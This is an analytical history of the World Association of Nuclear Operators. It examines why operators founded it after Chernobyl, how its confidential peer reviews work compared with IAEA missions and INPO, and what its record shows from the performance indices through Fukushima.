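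Western operators could not count on the public to judge their reactors separately from Soviet ones, so they could protect their own programmes only by making a second Chernobyl less likely. They neither owned nor licensed the Soviet plants, so they could not require repairs and had to persuade the people who ran them. Ingemar Engkvist, a later chief executive of WANO, explained the founders' reasoning in World Nuclear News' *WANO's Ingemar Engkvist on how nuclear industry helps each other*, saying the industry realised that it could not let any station operate in isolation.

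Marshall also openly wanted to improve the public's view of nuclear power. He wrote in 1986 that public perception was the industry's biggest single task and that communication would be "almost more important than technical improvement". Two years before Chernobyl, he had helped to stage a rail crash to show that a flask for nuclear waste would survive one. As Mayer and colleagues describe, he spent much of his later time at the CEGB repairing the image of nuclear power and advising the government on the sale of the electricity industry. He wanted to privatise the CEGB in one piece, including its nuclear plants, so he presumably needed investors as well as voters to trust those plants. The government abandoned the nuclear part of the sale in November 1989 and he resigned in protest, but he remained chairman of WANO until 1993.

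### What the Soviet side wanted

The Soviet leadership did not intend to give up nuclear power. Soon after the Chernobyl accident, Mikhail Gorbachev declared that the future of the world economy could "hardly be imagined" without it. Andronik Petrosyants, who chaired the Soviet atomic energy committee, set out the country's plans in *The Soviet Union and the development of nuclear power* (1986). About 70% of the population lived in the European part of the country, while much of the energy resources lay in the Asian part, so Petrosyants thought it made economic sense to build nuclear plants near the demand. In 1987 the government still planned to raise nuclear capacity from 28,000 megawatts to about 150,000 by 2000, and to switch from the RBMK to pressurised water reactors, which other countries also used.

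This gave Soviet officials a reason to want foreign experience, since they planned to run many more reactors of a kind Western operators knew well. They also needed people at home and abroad to believe that the new plants would be safe. When Blix visited Moscow in 1986, he found that the Soviet authorities were the first to urge international cooperation on safety. After meeting American experts, Petrosyants said he hoped that they had "broken the ice of mistrust". But when an NRC team toured Soviet plants in March 1987, including two undamaged reactors at Chernobyl, it reported that the Soviet experts were not eager to discuss formal cooperation and would agree only to more talks.

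The Soviet ministry also differed from an American utility. It had no shareholders, and its plants did much more than generate electricity. The director of Khmelnitsky told his American hosts that people at a Soviet plant provided a service for the state. His plant had 5,500 employees but needed only 1,200 to run it. The others worked elsewhere in the town, in places such as the hotel and the swimming pool, and the plant supplied the town's heat and hot water. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the government merged the ministry in 1989 with the one responsible for nuclear weapons. A separate operating organisation, Rosenergoatom, did not appear until 1992.

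So the two sides did not have the same stake. Western operators were worried about the next accident at a Soviet plant. There is little sign that the Soviet ministry worried nearly as much about an accident in France or Nebraska, though one would probably have hurt its building programme. Its position was closer to that of the weak operator in the worked example, whose repairs the others have a reason to help pay for. An association can rest on a bargain of this kind, but its members are not quite the equals, each afraid of an accident at the others' plants, that WANO's later accounts suggest.

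### "An accident anywhere is an accident everywhere"

People often sum up the shared stake in this sentence, which Blix used in *The Prospects of Nuclear Power in View of Chernobyl*, a lecture at Fudan University in Shanghai on 9 September 1987, a month before the Paris meeting. He was explaining why governments, not the companies that ran the plants, had turned to the IAEA after the accident. He may not have been the first to use the sentence, and neither of the 1989 press reports quotes anyone saying it at the Moscow meeting.

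The sentence has since had at least two meanings, and only the second describes the stake that operators share. A University of Southern California page applies a version of it to radioactive fallout, which reached countries from Finland to South Africa. Dale Klein, a commissioner of the American nuclear regulator, said that an accident anywhere is in effect an accident everywhere "given the impact it has on public confidence", in remarks printed in Occupational Health & Safety's *Commissioner Dale E. Klein of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009).

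WANO words this slightly differently in its own history, writing that Chernobyl "made it clear that an event at one plant impacted every plant". Lukowski uses the same words in her account of Fort Calhoun. Both texts date from decades after the founding, so they are better evidence of how the industry remembers its motives than of what the executives told each other in 1987.

### Operators and governments compared

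While the operators were planning WANO, the American and Soviet governments were negotiating their own reactor safety agreement. Thomas Wellock, historian at the American regulator, the NRC, writes in *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom* that the first talks after Chernobyl went well, but American military representatives strongly opposed the initiative. One official remembered an officer who stood on a chair at an interagency meeting and told the others that they were ruining their grandchildren's lives by negotiating with the Soviets. The agreement needed the support of Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev, who jointly called for it in December 1987. The two sides signed it on 26 April 1988, the second anniversary of the accident, and set up ten working groups on regulation, operations, research and radiation protection.

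The governments therefore reached their agreement a year before the operators did, but it involved little contact between the people who ran the plants. In October 1989, officials at the Department of Energy (1989) called it "primarily a passive exchange of information". The secretary of energy, James Watkins, wanted a more active programme on procedures, training and the analysis of incidents. He wrote to Pate that he wanted INPO to take part, and told the NRC that the main exchange should be between American operators and the Soviets responsible for running plants.

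His officials expected the Department of Defense to object that helping the Soviets run civilian reactors better might also help them run their military ones. They also warned that finding out which Soviet officials to deal with might take months, because the Soviet nuclear establishment was reorganising. Five months after the Moscow meeting, Watkins turned to INPO rather than WANO, which suggests that the new association was not yet giving Soviet plants much practical help.

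Still, treating safety as a technical and commercial matter made it easier for the operators to cooperate. Two plant managers could compare emergency procedures without either government conceding that its reactors were dangerous, and without first settling disputes over weapons, trade or Afghanistan. The British government sent nobody to the Moscow meeting because, as a minister explained in Hansard, WANO was "independent of Government", though he welcomed it and supported its aims. Marshall later used the same approach when he set up a users' group for Soviet-built reactors, so that operators in the former Soviet Union could keep working together on a non-political basis after their countries separated.

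The founders also divided the association into regional centres, which Pate thought had been invaluable in overcoming differences of language and culture. Members could choose a centre by the origin of their reactors. Romania joined the Atlanta centre because it had built a Canadian-designed plant and wanted to stay close to Canada, and Slovenia joined because it had an American plant. By 2002 every member of the Moscow centre with a working plant ran at least one Russian-designed reactor. In practice, this kept most of the old Soviet bloc together for an uncontroversial engineering reason.

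Operators could also continue their exchanges where governments had stopped talking. In 2002 the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, was considering resuming his agency's safety dialogue with India and asked Pate for advice. WANO had worked with the Indian operator throughout the suspension of that dialogue. Pakistan's operator belonged to the same two regional centres as India's, and Iran's had just joined WANO through its Moscow centre.

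The independence was limited, because Walske had needed Washington's approval to invite the Soviets, and nobody could visit a Soviet plant without the Soviet state's permission. Operators also gave up some of the leverage that governments had. Watkins wanted the Soviets to agree to milestones so that he could check whether they were applying the lessons, but WANO had no equivalent in 1989.

### Other explanations for the founding

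The most obvious alternative to the shared stake as an explanation is public relations. The Los Angeles Times said the association had two purposes, to prevent accidents and to improve public image. The two explanations overlap, because operators stand to lose public consent, among other things. They differ on whether the founders wanted safer plants or would have settled for reassuring the public, as some chemical companies apparently did with Responsible Care.

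The lack of inspections in 1989 is some evidence that operators founded WANO to reassure the public. But operators who wanted only that would have had little reason to report their mishaps to each other, and every reason to advertise the association. WANO has instead stayed out of public view. Twenty years later, John Ritch, who led the industry's trade association, described its work as "largely unpublicized" in a letter quoted in World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Marshall also lobbied Western countries for money and technology to make reactors in the former Soviet Union safer, which drew attention to how bad some of them were and so was more likely to alarm the public than reassure it.

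Operators may also have wanted to head off an international regulator. In 1986, Blix reported that governments were discussing whether to make some of the IAEA's safety standards binding minimum rules. A West German contribution printed just before Marshall's article in the Chinese edition of the IAEA's bulletin called for an international agreement on standards and for international safety teams to have access to plants. *Chernobyl Post-Mortem*, an August 1986 editorial in the Los Angeles Times, saw a "crying need" for the agency to pay more attention to reactor safety but doubted that it was ready or able to clamp down on states.

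The doubt was justified, since Blix himself thought obligatory inspections unlikely. The IAEA had adopted rules in 1960 that let it send safety inspectors to some of the projects it assisted, but according to Washington it never carried out an inspection without an invitation. In 1976 it rewrote the rules to refer to "safety missions" instead. By the time the executives met in Paris, governments had already settled for conventions on notification and emergency help. Operators trying to head off binding rules would have been organising against a threat that had mostly passed, and they signed a cooperation agreement with the IAEA, their supposed rival, within a month of founding WANO. Some of them may have hoped to keep binding rules off the agenda for good. Letters from 1986 or 1987 in which utilities lobbied their governments against such rules would make this explanation much stronger.

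Gorbachev's opening to the West better explains the timing. The Soviet and American governments had restarted their safety talks after the 1985 summit, before the Chernobyl accident, and it is hard to imagine Western executives signing a charter in Moscow in 1982. No worldwide association followed Three Mile Island, which may have been because of the political freeze or because that accident did much less harm to other countries' nuclear programmes than Chernobyl did. The opening made Soviet participation possible but did not give Western utilities a reason to want it. Indian and Pakistani operators were later both members, which also suggests that operators can cooperate without a thaw between their governments, at least once an association exists.

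INPO's example explains much of WANO's form, but not why executives from 29 countries went to Paris to look for a model. Meserve told Pate that the international industry had had "a readily available model" in him and INPO, and Pate described how the founders had "basically married" the two organisations in Atlanta, where they shared a building. Without INPO, the executives might have needed much longer to agree on what to set up. But they left out its accreditation of training and, at first, its plant evaluations, the parts that most exposed weak operators.

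The shared stake remains the best explanation of why Western operators wanted the Soviets in the association. If they had only wanted to exchange technical advice, they could have done so among themselves, with fewer translators and no objections from the military. The shared stake explains the Soviets' motives less well, because technical help and the future of their own building programme probably mattered more to them.

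Most of the evidence about motives comes from speeches, articles and recollections, in which executives had reason to present themselves as responsible. Records of what they told their own boards before October 1987, and of how much money they were willing to spend on the weakest plants, would be better evidence. Marshall's papers are at Churchill College, Cambridge, but most of the letters date from the last six years of his life, when WANO already existed.

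## Confidential peer review: how it works and what pressure it exerts

Peer review was not part of WANO's original programme. Zack Pate told the NRC in 2002 that WANO first tried it in 1992 and 1993, with two pilot reviews in each of its four regions. Representatives of the host plants praised the reviews at the next general meetings, and other members gradually agreed to take part. Peer review became a regular programme only in about 1995. WANO then aimed to review half of the world's plants by 2000 and reviewed 62%. By May 2002, it had reviewed or scheduled reviews for 93% of them.

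Operators had good reasons to hesitate, because a review could expose a weak operator and the stronger ones had to lend experienced staff for weeks to inspect a plant they didn't own. But reviews met the two needs in the worked example, since they found the weak plants and spread the effort.

### A review from start to finish

*Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), written for a research project funded by the European Commission, describes the procedure in some detail. It relies on WANO's documents and on meetings with its staff in Paris, so it is better evidence of how WANO intends a review to work than of how one goes at a typical plant.

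Before a review, WANO staff visit the plant, and its managers prepare a package of information for each reviewer. Many plants also assess themselves first, sometimes to find problems before the reviewers do and so receive fewer findings. Even when that is the motive, they correct real faults. Pate said that WANO sometimes thought the preparation was about half the benefit of a review.

The team has a leader, an assistant leader and usually two reviewers for each area of the plant's work. A full review in 2003 covered ten areas:

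- organisation and administration
- operations
- maintenance
- engineering
- radiological protection
- use of operating experience
- chemistry
- training
- fire protection
- emergency preparedness

The reviewers who aren't WANO staff all come from other nuclear plants. They are reimbursed only for their direct costs, so their employers in effect donate their time.

Pate described to the NRC the team that reviewed Loviisa, a Finnish plant with Soviet-designed reactors, where he had attended the final meeting. Of the 16 or so people on the team, nine came from members of the Moscow centre, mostly from Russia but also from Ukraine, the Paks plant in Hungary and a Czech plant. Four or five came from elsewhere in Europe, including the French utility EDF. Two came from the Atlanta centre and one from the Tokyo centre. About 12 spoke Russian, so the team worked in Russian, with interpreters for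 the rest, and wrote its final report in English. Pate called the team typical but admitted that the regional centres sometimes picked only their own people, which left out reviewers used to a different style of management.

Reviewers spend about three weeks on each review, so a team of 16 uses 48 working weeks, or roughly one person's working year. With about 200 plants, the number in 2002, reviewing each one every four years with teams of that size would take about 50 working years annually. That is a lot of experienced staff time, but a small expense for companies that run nuclear reactors.

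The reviewers spend the first week training and getting to know the plant. In the second, they watch people work, talk to them, and compare what they see with WANO's *Performance Objectives and Criteria*, which describes good performance in each area. WANO (2019) announced a revised version and offers the document in eight languages. It gives reviewers from different countries a shared language for their findings, according to *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices in Japan* (Zhou, Luo and Lee, 2026). Reviewers still depend a good deal on their own experience. Wahlström and colleagues call the method "bottom-up" because it starts from particular things a reviewer noticed rather than from a list of rules to check.

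A reviewer who finds a fire door propped open, for example, records the fact without opinion or blame and brings it to the team's daily meeting. The others then ask "so what?", because one open door may mean nothing, but several, together with an unreported broken alarm, may mean that the plant does not take fire seriously. The team also meets the plant's representatives every day so that they can correct mistakes.

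In the last week, the reviewers group their observations under headings and write up the important weaknesses as areas for improvement. They also record strengths that other plants could copy. A senior "exit representative" joins them to make sure they understand and agree on what they will report. The team leader and the exit representative finish the report over the next three to five weeks, and the leader presents it to the operator's chief executive and the station manager at an exit meeting. WANO treats the station manager as the customer. The operator decides what to do about each finding, and a follow-up team later returns to see what has changed.

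The reviewers also take ideas home. A reviewer from a Spanish plant who spends three weeks at Loviisa sees how others solve familiar problems. Pate counted this among the three main benefits of a review, along with the preparation and the findings.

### Intervals and ratings

In 2002 a member could still decline a review. WANO's goal was that every member have some outside review at least every three years and a WANO review at least every six. This left room for countries with their own arrangements. American plants had an INPO evaluation every two years, and by then about one in four of these was a WANO review with several foreigners on the team. EDF ran its own internal system, and German utilities did something similar.

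WANO tightened its peer review schedule after the Fukushima accident in 2011. According to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), members now have to host a review of each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. Every six years they must also have a corporate review, which examines how headquarters governs, monitors, staffs and communicates with its plants. A review by another organisation can count towards the four-year cycle if WANO judges it as thorough as its own. WANO says it is working on this with INPO, the IAEA and JANSI (the Japanese industry's safety body).

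New reactors get a separate review before they start. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) schedules it for one to two months before the operator first loads fuel, when the main tests on the hot but unfuelled plant are complete.

After a plant review, WANO also gives the chief executive a confidential score, from 1 for the best plants to 5 for the worst, which shows how the plant's safety compares with the rest of the world's. In 2002 the score was optional, and only about a quarter of the countries asked for it. By 2018 it was a standard part of every review. A chief executive can easily read a long report on strengths and weaknesses as good news, and a poor score makes that much harder.

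A declining plant can get much worse in the four years between full reviews. WANO's *Overview of services* describes a newer system in which staff also track each plant's performance data between reviews, discuss the results among themselves, and put the plant in a category that determines how much help it gets. They then tell its executives. Tom Mitchell, as outgoing chairman, described this to World Nuclear News as a gradual move away from relying mainly on a full review every few years.

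### Missions by the IAEA

The IAEA's reviews predate WANO's. It started sending Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) to plants in 1982, and demand for them rose sharply after Chernobyl. The work at the plant is similar, but a government has to request the mission. According to Washington, writing in 1997, a typical team had ten to twelve experts from plants, utilities and regulators, usually with at least ten years' experience, along with some IAEA staff. The pool of candidates was so small that most of them knew or had heard of each other, and no government had ever refused a candidate.

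| | WANO plant review | IAEA OSART mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who arranges it | The operator, which now owes one every four years | The government, when it chooses |
| Outside reviewers | Staff of other operators | Staff of operators and regulators |
| Time | About three weeks | About three weeks for a full mission |
| Who receives the report | The chief executive and station manager | The national authorities |
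| What the public sees | Nothing, as a rule | Summaries of findings, and often more |
| Follow-up | After two years | After 12 to 18 months |

The IAEA's *OSART Mission Highlights 2016-2018* is part of a series that summarises the findings of missions and follow-up visits. Wahlström and colleagues think mission reports tend to be "quite diplomatic" because governments agree to the missions and the results often become public in some form.

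Publication has not made governments follow the missions' advice. Washington reports the complaint that states ignore many of the recommendations, perhaps because they wanted approval more than advice. IAEA teams have sometimes warned that continuing to run a reactor without improvements would be imprudent, but the state still decides whether to run it.

### Who may see a WANO report

WANO's policy is to keep review results within its own community. Members receive general lessons from the reviews in an internal report. But the policy lets an operator show its results to its regulator. Pate thought forbidding this would be unwise and that many operators, perhaps most, shared their reports. He said regulators who asked could generally see them and had kept them confidential. In the United States, the NRC's inspectors at each plant can read the INPO evaluation there.

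So the reports are hidden mainly from residents, journalists, shareholders and researchers. In a country with an active regulator, the usual complaint about secrecy is weaker because the body that can close the plant may well have read the findings. But staff may also know that the regulator can ask for the report, which weakens WANO's argument that confidentiality lets them speak freely.

### Does the work need to be confidential?

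WANO considers a strict code of confidentiality essential to honest exchange, World Nuclear News reported on the organization's twentieth anniversary. José Gago, who succeeded Mitchell as chairman, has made the same case. The argument depends on three debatable claims: that staff tell reviewers more if the findings stay confidential, that this helps reviewers find faults they would otherwise miss, and that operators correct those faults without public pressure.

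Staff are plausibly more candid in private. A maintenance manager who expects to see an admission in the newspaper, or to hear a lawyer read it out at a licensing hearing, has good reason to say little. Wahlström and colleagues think an open conversation is far easier if at least the details are confidential. However, staff may be more afraid of their bosses, who get the report, than of the public. The rule against criticising individuals probably protects them better than the rule against publication. Even in a confidential review, the team leader tones down blunt statements.

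Some published reviews have been harsh too. In the 1990s, a review of all of Ontario Hydro's nuclear plants in Canada led to several of them being shut down for long periods, and the full text appeared on the company's website. This shows that a published review can be candid when the company wants a frank assessment. It is weaker evidence of what staff would say at a company whose managers don't want one.

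Reviewers who do the same job every day are good at spotting problems in how others do it, and may have tried the same shortcuts themselves. Much of what they find comes from watching, so it depends less on what staff choose to admit, though an operator that distrusts the team can limit how much the team learns in three weeks. But people from the same industry tend to take the same things for granted. Wahlström and colleagues suggested adding an occasional reviewer from an airline, a hospital or the offshore industry.

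The reviews also largely leave out a plant's design. Pate told the NRC that WANO's teams looked at it only minimally. Since Fukushima, they have checked whether operators properly manage the design features that safety depends on, but they do not evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it. A team working under these rules at Chernobyl in 1985 could well have found poor training and a casual attitude to procedures. It would not have been looking for the fault in the control rods, though a reviewer from Ignalina might have mentioned it.

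Confidentiality is supposed to make the reviews effective, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing the reports with what later happened at the plants, so it is hard to tell how many faults the reviews find or miss. Zhou and colleagues identify the limited disclosure of results as an obstacle to research on the effects of WANO's work.

Some operators clearly act on the findings without anyone outside knowing about them. WANO's *Peer review a potent catalyst for change* describes a Kansai Electric plant in Japan whose leaders watched managers at work and shared the results with the group to create friendly peer pressure. With help from headquarters, the plant also regularly assessed itself on matters such as fire protection and keeping stray objects out of equipment. WANO later saw significant improvement in the areas it had criticised. However, WANO chose this example itself and was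 unlikely to write about a plant that had done nothing.

Wahlström and colleagues report that reviewers keep encountering other findings, and that WANO's staff confirmed this and had no clear view of how best to deal with it. The researchers suggest that a finding may be too abstract to connect with anyone's daily work, that it may reflect a conflict within the organisation that has no good solution, or that managers may have too many urgent problems. None of these explanations involves a lack of motive, so publishing the findings would not necessarily help. But managers who are short of time do what others press them to do, and they can easily put off a finding that no outsider has seen.

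The most damaging objection to confidentiality is that it keeps people outside the industry, such as neighbours, lenders and members of parliament, from pressing an operator to fix its problems. Investors can't react to a poor rating if they never hear of it. The public can know that inspections take place but not what they find, so an operator can take credit for being reviewed without correcting much. WANO is better than Responsible Care was in its early years because it sends inspectors, but outsiders still can't check the results.

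Critics of the IAEA's missions have suggested publishing the names of poor performers. Washington notes that those plants might then stop asking for missions. This is less of a problem for WANO now that every member must accept a review, but an operator can still coach its staff to reveal nothing to the reviewers.

On balance, WANO has a good case for keeping confidential what staff tell reviewers and the notes reviewers take. The case for confidentiality is weaker when a follow-up team finds that an operator has still done nothing about a serious weakness. By then WANO knows about the weakness, so it gains less from further candour and more from outside pressure. It could pass such findings to the regulator without revealing who said what. But operators who expected this would argue harder over the wording of every area for improvement.

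### The pressure of colleagues

WANO cannot fine a member or close its plant. According to Washington, peer review in general works because falling short in front of colleagues can hurt a person's reputation and career. A scientist who presents poor data to a committee of peers risks their scorn and may later miss out on a grant or promotion.

INPO has taken this idea further than WANO. In an account published by the NRC, INPO says that American operators gave it ample authority to press individual members to change, and links this to their recognition that any one utility's actions affect them all. INPO rates plants from 1 to 5, and Rees describes closed meetings at which its head showed the chief executives of the whole industry each other's ratings. An executive whose plant had a poor rating had to sit among people who now knew that it was more likely to have an accident, and who could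 lose money if it did. Most executives would want to improve a poor rating before the next year's meeting.

The plants' insurers have also looked at INPO's ratings, so operators have a financial reason to care about maintenance, in addition to their executives' pride.

WANO gets some of the same effect from performance data. Every plant reports figures to a central database, such as unplanned losses of output and workers' radiation exposure, and members can see which quarter of the world's plants they fall into. Pate found that this strongly motivated plant managers. Those near the bottom would look up the best performers and ask them for advice, and WANO only had to run the database. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, said he had noticed that regulators in other countries suspected operators of manipulating such figures. Pate replied that WANO compared plants with each other and sometimes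 checked the data during reviews. It had found errors but, as far as he knew, no deliberate misreporting.

### INPO's letter to Commonwealth Edison

Embarrassment works only on people who care what their colleagues think. In the 1990s, Commonwealth Edison, Chicago's electric utility, ran the largest nuclear programme in the United States. Its plants had appeared regularly on the NRC's watch list since 1986, and it had paid more than $6 million in fines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Expert Panel Blasts Nuke Plant Operator*.

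INPO bypassed ComEd's managers and briefed its board of directors in March 1996. When that did not achieve enough, INPO briefed the board again in September 1997, this time with a very blunt report. According to Nuclear Engineering International, INPO told the board that ComEd was the only large American nuclear utility that had never had the right culture for running nuclear plants well. Over four and a half years, 104 people had held the top 30 jobs at its plants. Managers spent so much time in meetings that some employees didn't know who their boss was.

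INPO was especially critical of the Zion plant, which had been out of service since February. A worker there had accidentally shut down one of the reactors, then broken procedures by trying to restart it at once. Two shifts of operators had also taken off their shirts at work to protest management policies. But INPO found that the Byron plant had operated well and that two others were improving.

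The report became public in late November. ComEd accepted it, and a senior executive said it was one of the reasons the company had hired Oliver Kingsley, who had helped turn around another utility's troubled nuclear programme. ComEd's *NGG Strategic Reform Initiatives* (1998), a plan it filed with the NRC in January, listed 13 reforms to address the problems INPO had raised with the board. They ranged from monthly performance reviews at each plant to a new organisational structure, and each had a named executive and a deadline.

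Edward McGaffigan, an NRC commissioner, later told Pate that his own agency's watch lists had not really got ComEd's attention but that INPO's letter had, with "a profound effect". The NRC had also been pressing ComEd, however. About a year before the report came out, it had taken the unusual step of requiring the company to explain how it would keep running its plants safely, and the 1998 plan covered ComEd's commitments to the NRC as well as INPO's criticisms. Pate himself played down the episode, saying that INPO had wrestled with ComEd for a long time and in the end just pushed harder.

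It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the board reading the report and how much came from the publicity. The first briefing was in March 1996, and 18 months later the problem had still not been solved. If the publicity made the difference, ComEd is an example of what INPO can achieve when its findings become public.

### WANO's disclosure about Chernobyl Unit 3

McGaffigan asked Pate whether WANO could ever do something similar. Pate said it would be rare, but that WANO's board had gone beyond the confidentiality policy once, early in his time as chairman, which began in 1997. A review team had found "some really troublesome situations" at Chernobyl Unit 3, which was still in use 11 years after the accident and was an RBMK like the reactor that exploded.

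In November 1997, Nilsen (1997) reported for the environmental group Bellona that a WANO inspection of the unit had found flawed equipment, poor fire protection and sloppy maintenance. This was probably the same review. Ukraine's own nuclear inspectors had just spent two weeks there and found management failings and violations of the rules that protect workers from radiation.

The board asked the Ukrainian operator to give the IAEA a summary of the report. It also informed the officials responsible for nuclear safety in the G7 countries. As a result, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, to encourage improvements at the unit. Pate called the board's decision a difficult one for WANO.

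The circumstances help to explain why the board made an exception and told the people who could do something about the plant. Peer pressure can persuade managers who have the means to fix a problem, but Ukraine's nuclear plants were very short of cash. Their customers had paid for only 6% of the electricity they used that year, and the operator was about to pay for Russian fuel partly in food and metals. The G7 countries had money and were already negotiating over the site. They had promised $300 million towards a new shelter over the destroyed reactor, and Kuchma had promised to close the remaining RBMKs by 2000, on conditions that included Western aid. Gore and Kuchma were due to chair a donors' conference in New York on 20 November.

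The board limited the disclosure by not publishing the report and by sending the summary through the operator rather than directly to the IAEA. Even so, the episode is a modest test of WANO's argument that members would cooperate only under complete confidentiality. If that were true, members should have become more reluctant to host reviews once the board had shown that it might make an exception. Instead, the programme kept growing, and by 2002 nearly every plant had hosted a review or agreed to a date. Members may have told the review teams less, but those figures would not show it.

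It is much harder to tell whether the disclosure made Unit 3 safer. The unit was already closed for repairs in November 1997, the Ukrainian inspectors were pressing for changes too, and governments had been arguing about its future for years.

### What INPO has and WANO lacks

An American operator that ignores INPO still has to deal with the NRC, which can shut its plant down. The two bodies can back each other up. McGaffigan recalled that somebody at INPO advised him, if INPO and the NRC disagreed about a plant, to believe whichever had the lower opinion of it. But a regulator may rely too heavily on the private body. In 1991 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examined whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight.

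No single regulator backs WANO. Pate told the NRC that regulators in some countries, which he declined to name, lacked independence or authority. An operator in such a country might show its regulator the whole report and still face no consequences. WANO's teams may do the most good there, because they may be the most demanding inspectors the plant sees, but the operator also has less to fear from ignoring them.

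INPO's letter worked on ComEd partly because the company had a board that could replace its managers. A state-owned operator has no shareholders and may answer to a minister who wants electricity this winter. This is one reason WANO's nearest equivalent to the ComEd letter had to go through foreign governments and a president.

The Price-Anderson Act and insurers' use of INPO's ratings also give American reactor owners closer financial ties to one another than WANO's members have. WANO's members work in many languages and legal systems, which makes it harder both to press a weak plant and to help it. INPO could send its own staff and experts from other utilities to a struggling American plant. Pate said WANO did little of this because each region would have to find helpers who shared the plant's language and culture.

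WANO has narrowed the gap since then by making reviews compulsory, rating every plant it reviews, and giving more help to the plants that need it most. But the threat of expulsion is not very useful, because expulsion would make the most sense against the worst operators, whose plants the other members most need to keep inspecting.

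## WANO's record: plant performance, Fukushima and the war in Ukraine

Nuclear plants ran much better in 2001 than in 1990, when WANO began to collect performance data. Zack Pate showed the NRC in 2002 that the lowest-scoring quarter of the world's reactors had risen from 42.5 to 78.9 on WANO's performance index. Other operators had the most reason to worry about these reactors, so this rise is probably the best single figure supporting the view that the shared stake made plants safer. How much it proves depends on what the index measures and what else changed in those eleven years.

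### What the index measures

The index combines several indicators that plants report to WANO, and gives some of them more weight than others. Pate showed the commissioners worldwide trends in the main ones, including:

- **Unit capability factor:** the share of its maximum output that a reactor was able to supply.
- **Unplanned capability loss factor:** the share of output lost to faults and unplanned shutdowns.
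- **Collective radiation exposure:** the total dose received by the people who work at the plant.
- **Industrial safety:** the rate of accidents at work.

Pate described favourable trends, including a rise of about 9% in the capability factor, which he compared to adding more than 40 reactors to the world's supply. Commissioner Greta Dicus asked whether total radiation exposure had fallen partly because plants were monitoring fewer people. Pate said he had not seriously thought about it, but that staff numbers had hardly changed in most countries outside the United States.

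These indicators show how smoothly a plant runs from day to day. Poor maintenance and careless work cause shutdowns and injuries, so a better score probably means better maintenance and more careful work. Commissioner Nils Diaz thought the most reliable plants probably also had very good safety records. But a good score is weak evidence about rare disasters, because a reactor behind a sea wall that is too low can run for decades without an unplanned shutdown.

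A plant may even achieve high output because its managers are afraid to stop it. Pate had worried about this in Armenia, which had brownouts whenever its one working reactor stopped. He expected the managers to keep it running regardless of the risk, but came away thinking that their sense of responsibility had made the plant safer. He may have been right, but he was relying on his impression from a visit, and no one could have told from the reactor's output whether he was.

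Later public figures are less detailed. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, told Nuclear Engineering International in 2016 that the indicators had improved steadily since WANO's founding and that most of the industry's performance met its goals. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*, the world's reactors produced 83.7% of their maximum output that year, up from 82.9% in 2024, and this share has been high since 2000. It measures only output, but it fits Diaz's remark in 2002 that the curves were flattening out as plants approached the best they could do.

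By the end of 2025, WANO was monitoring more than 400 reactors between reviews, with new results every quarter. Dalton (2026), in *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*, reports that the monitoring covers about 60 indicators. Some, such as a growing maintenance backlog, can reveal problems before they cause a shutdown.

### How much of the improvement came from WANO

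King and Lenox tested Responsible Care by comparing its members with chemical companies that had not joined. Nobody can do the same for WANO because every operator belongs to it. Plants had their first peer reviews at different times between 1992 and 2010, so a researcher could check whether their scores rose faster afterwards, but this would require plant-by-plant results, which WANO shares only with its members.

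Much else changed over the same period. Pate himself called the NRC's new oversight system a "huge improvement" on the old one. Western governments paid for safety work at Soviet-designed plants. Some weak reactors closed, including the last one at Chernobyl in December 2000. Closing a weak reactor raises the lowest quarter's score even if no other reactor improves, and adding a good new reactor has a similar effect.

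The index covered only 373 of the more than 400 reactors running in 1990. In 2001 it covered 428, essentially every operating reactor. If the reactors missing in 1990 were among the worst performers, Pate's figures understate the improvement. Members also report the data themselves, although Pate knew of no case of deliberate misreporting.

Operators also had a commercial reason to improve. A utility that gets 9% more electricity from a reactor it has already built earns more money, whether or not it worries about accidents at other plants. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (Blandford and May, 2012), a survey of what the industry changed after its accidents, found that operators more often adopted lessons that also made their plants more efficient, such as standard procedures, than lessons such as flood defences, which cost money immediately and guarded against a disaster that might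 never happen. WANO's index mostly reflects improvements that also make plants more efficient.

Managers of low-scoring plants used WANO's data to find better plants to learn from, so WANO probably deserves some of the credit, though nobody can say how much. The index also can't show whether the shared stake led any operator to spend money guarding against a disaster that might never happen. The accident at Fukushima is a much harder test of WANO's record.

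### What WANO missed at Fukushima

In February 2010, WANO told its general meeting that every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received a peer review, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International. Those plants included Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down 13 months later. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) discusses reviews by WANO, the IAEA and a Japanese industry institute among the company's earlier safety efforts.

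INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012), which came from a study TEPCO had requested, reported that the Fukushima Daiichi plant was in good condition on the morning of 11 March 2011, with well-maintained equipment and well-organised work spaces. A team of nine from INPO, American utilities and WANO visited in April 2012 and interviewed the staff. When the earthquake struck, the three working reactors shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators replaced the lost outside power.

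The first of seven tsunamis arrived 41 minutes after the earthquake. The highest wave reached about 14 to 15 metres. TEPCO had designed the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the ground at Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the sea. Water flooded the generators and switchgear, and without cooling, the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated. The accident forced more than 140,000 people from their homes.

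WANO's reviewers had not been looking for this weakness. Prozesky acknowledged in 2016 that WANO's scope had excluded a plant's "design basis", meaning the events it is designed to withstand, and any problems from events beyond it. Reviewers could judge how well the staff maintained a diesel generator, but it was not their job to ask whether it stood high enough above the sea. WANO expanded its scope only after Fukushima, adding emergency preparedness and the management of severe accidents, meaning what staff do once a core starts to melt. Wahlström and colleagues had already listed emergency preparedness among the areas of a full review in 2003, so reviewers probably looked at it in some form before Fukushima.

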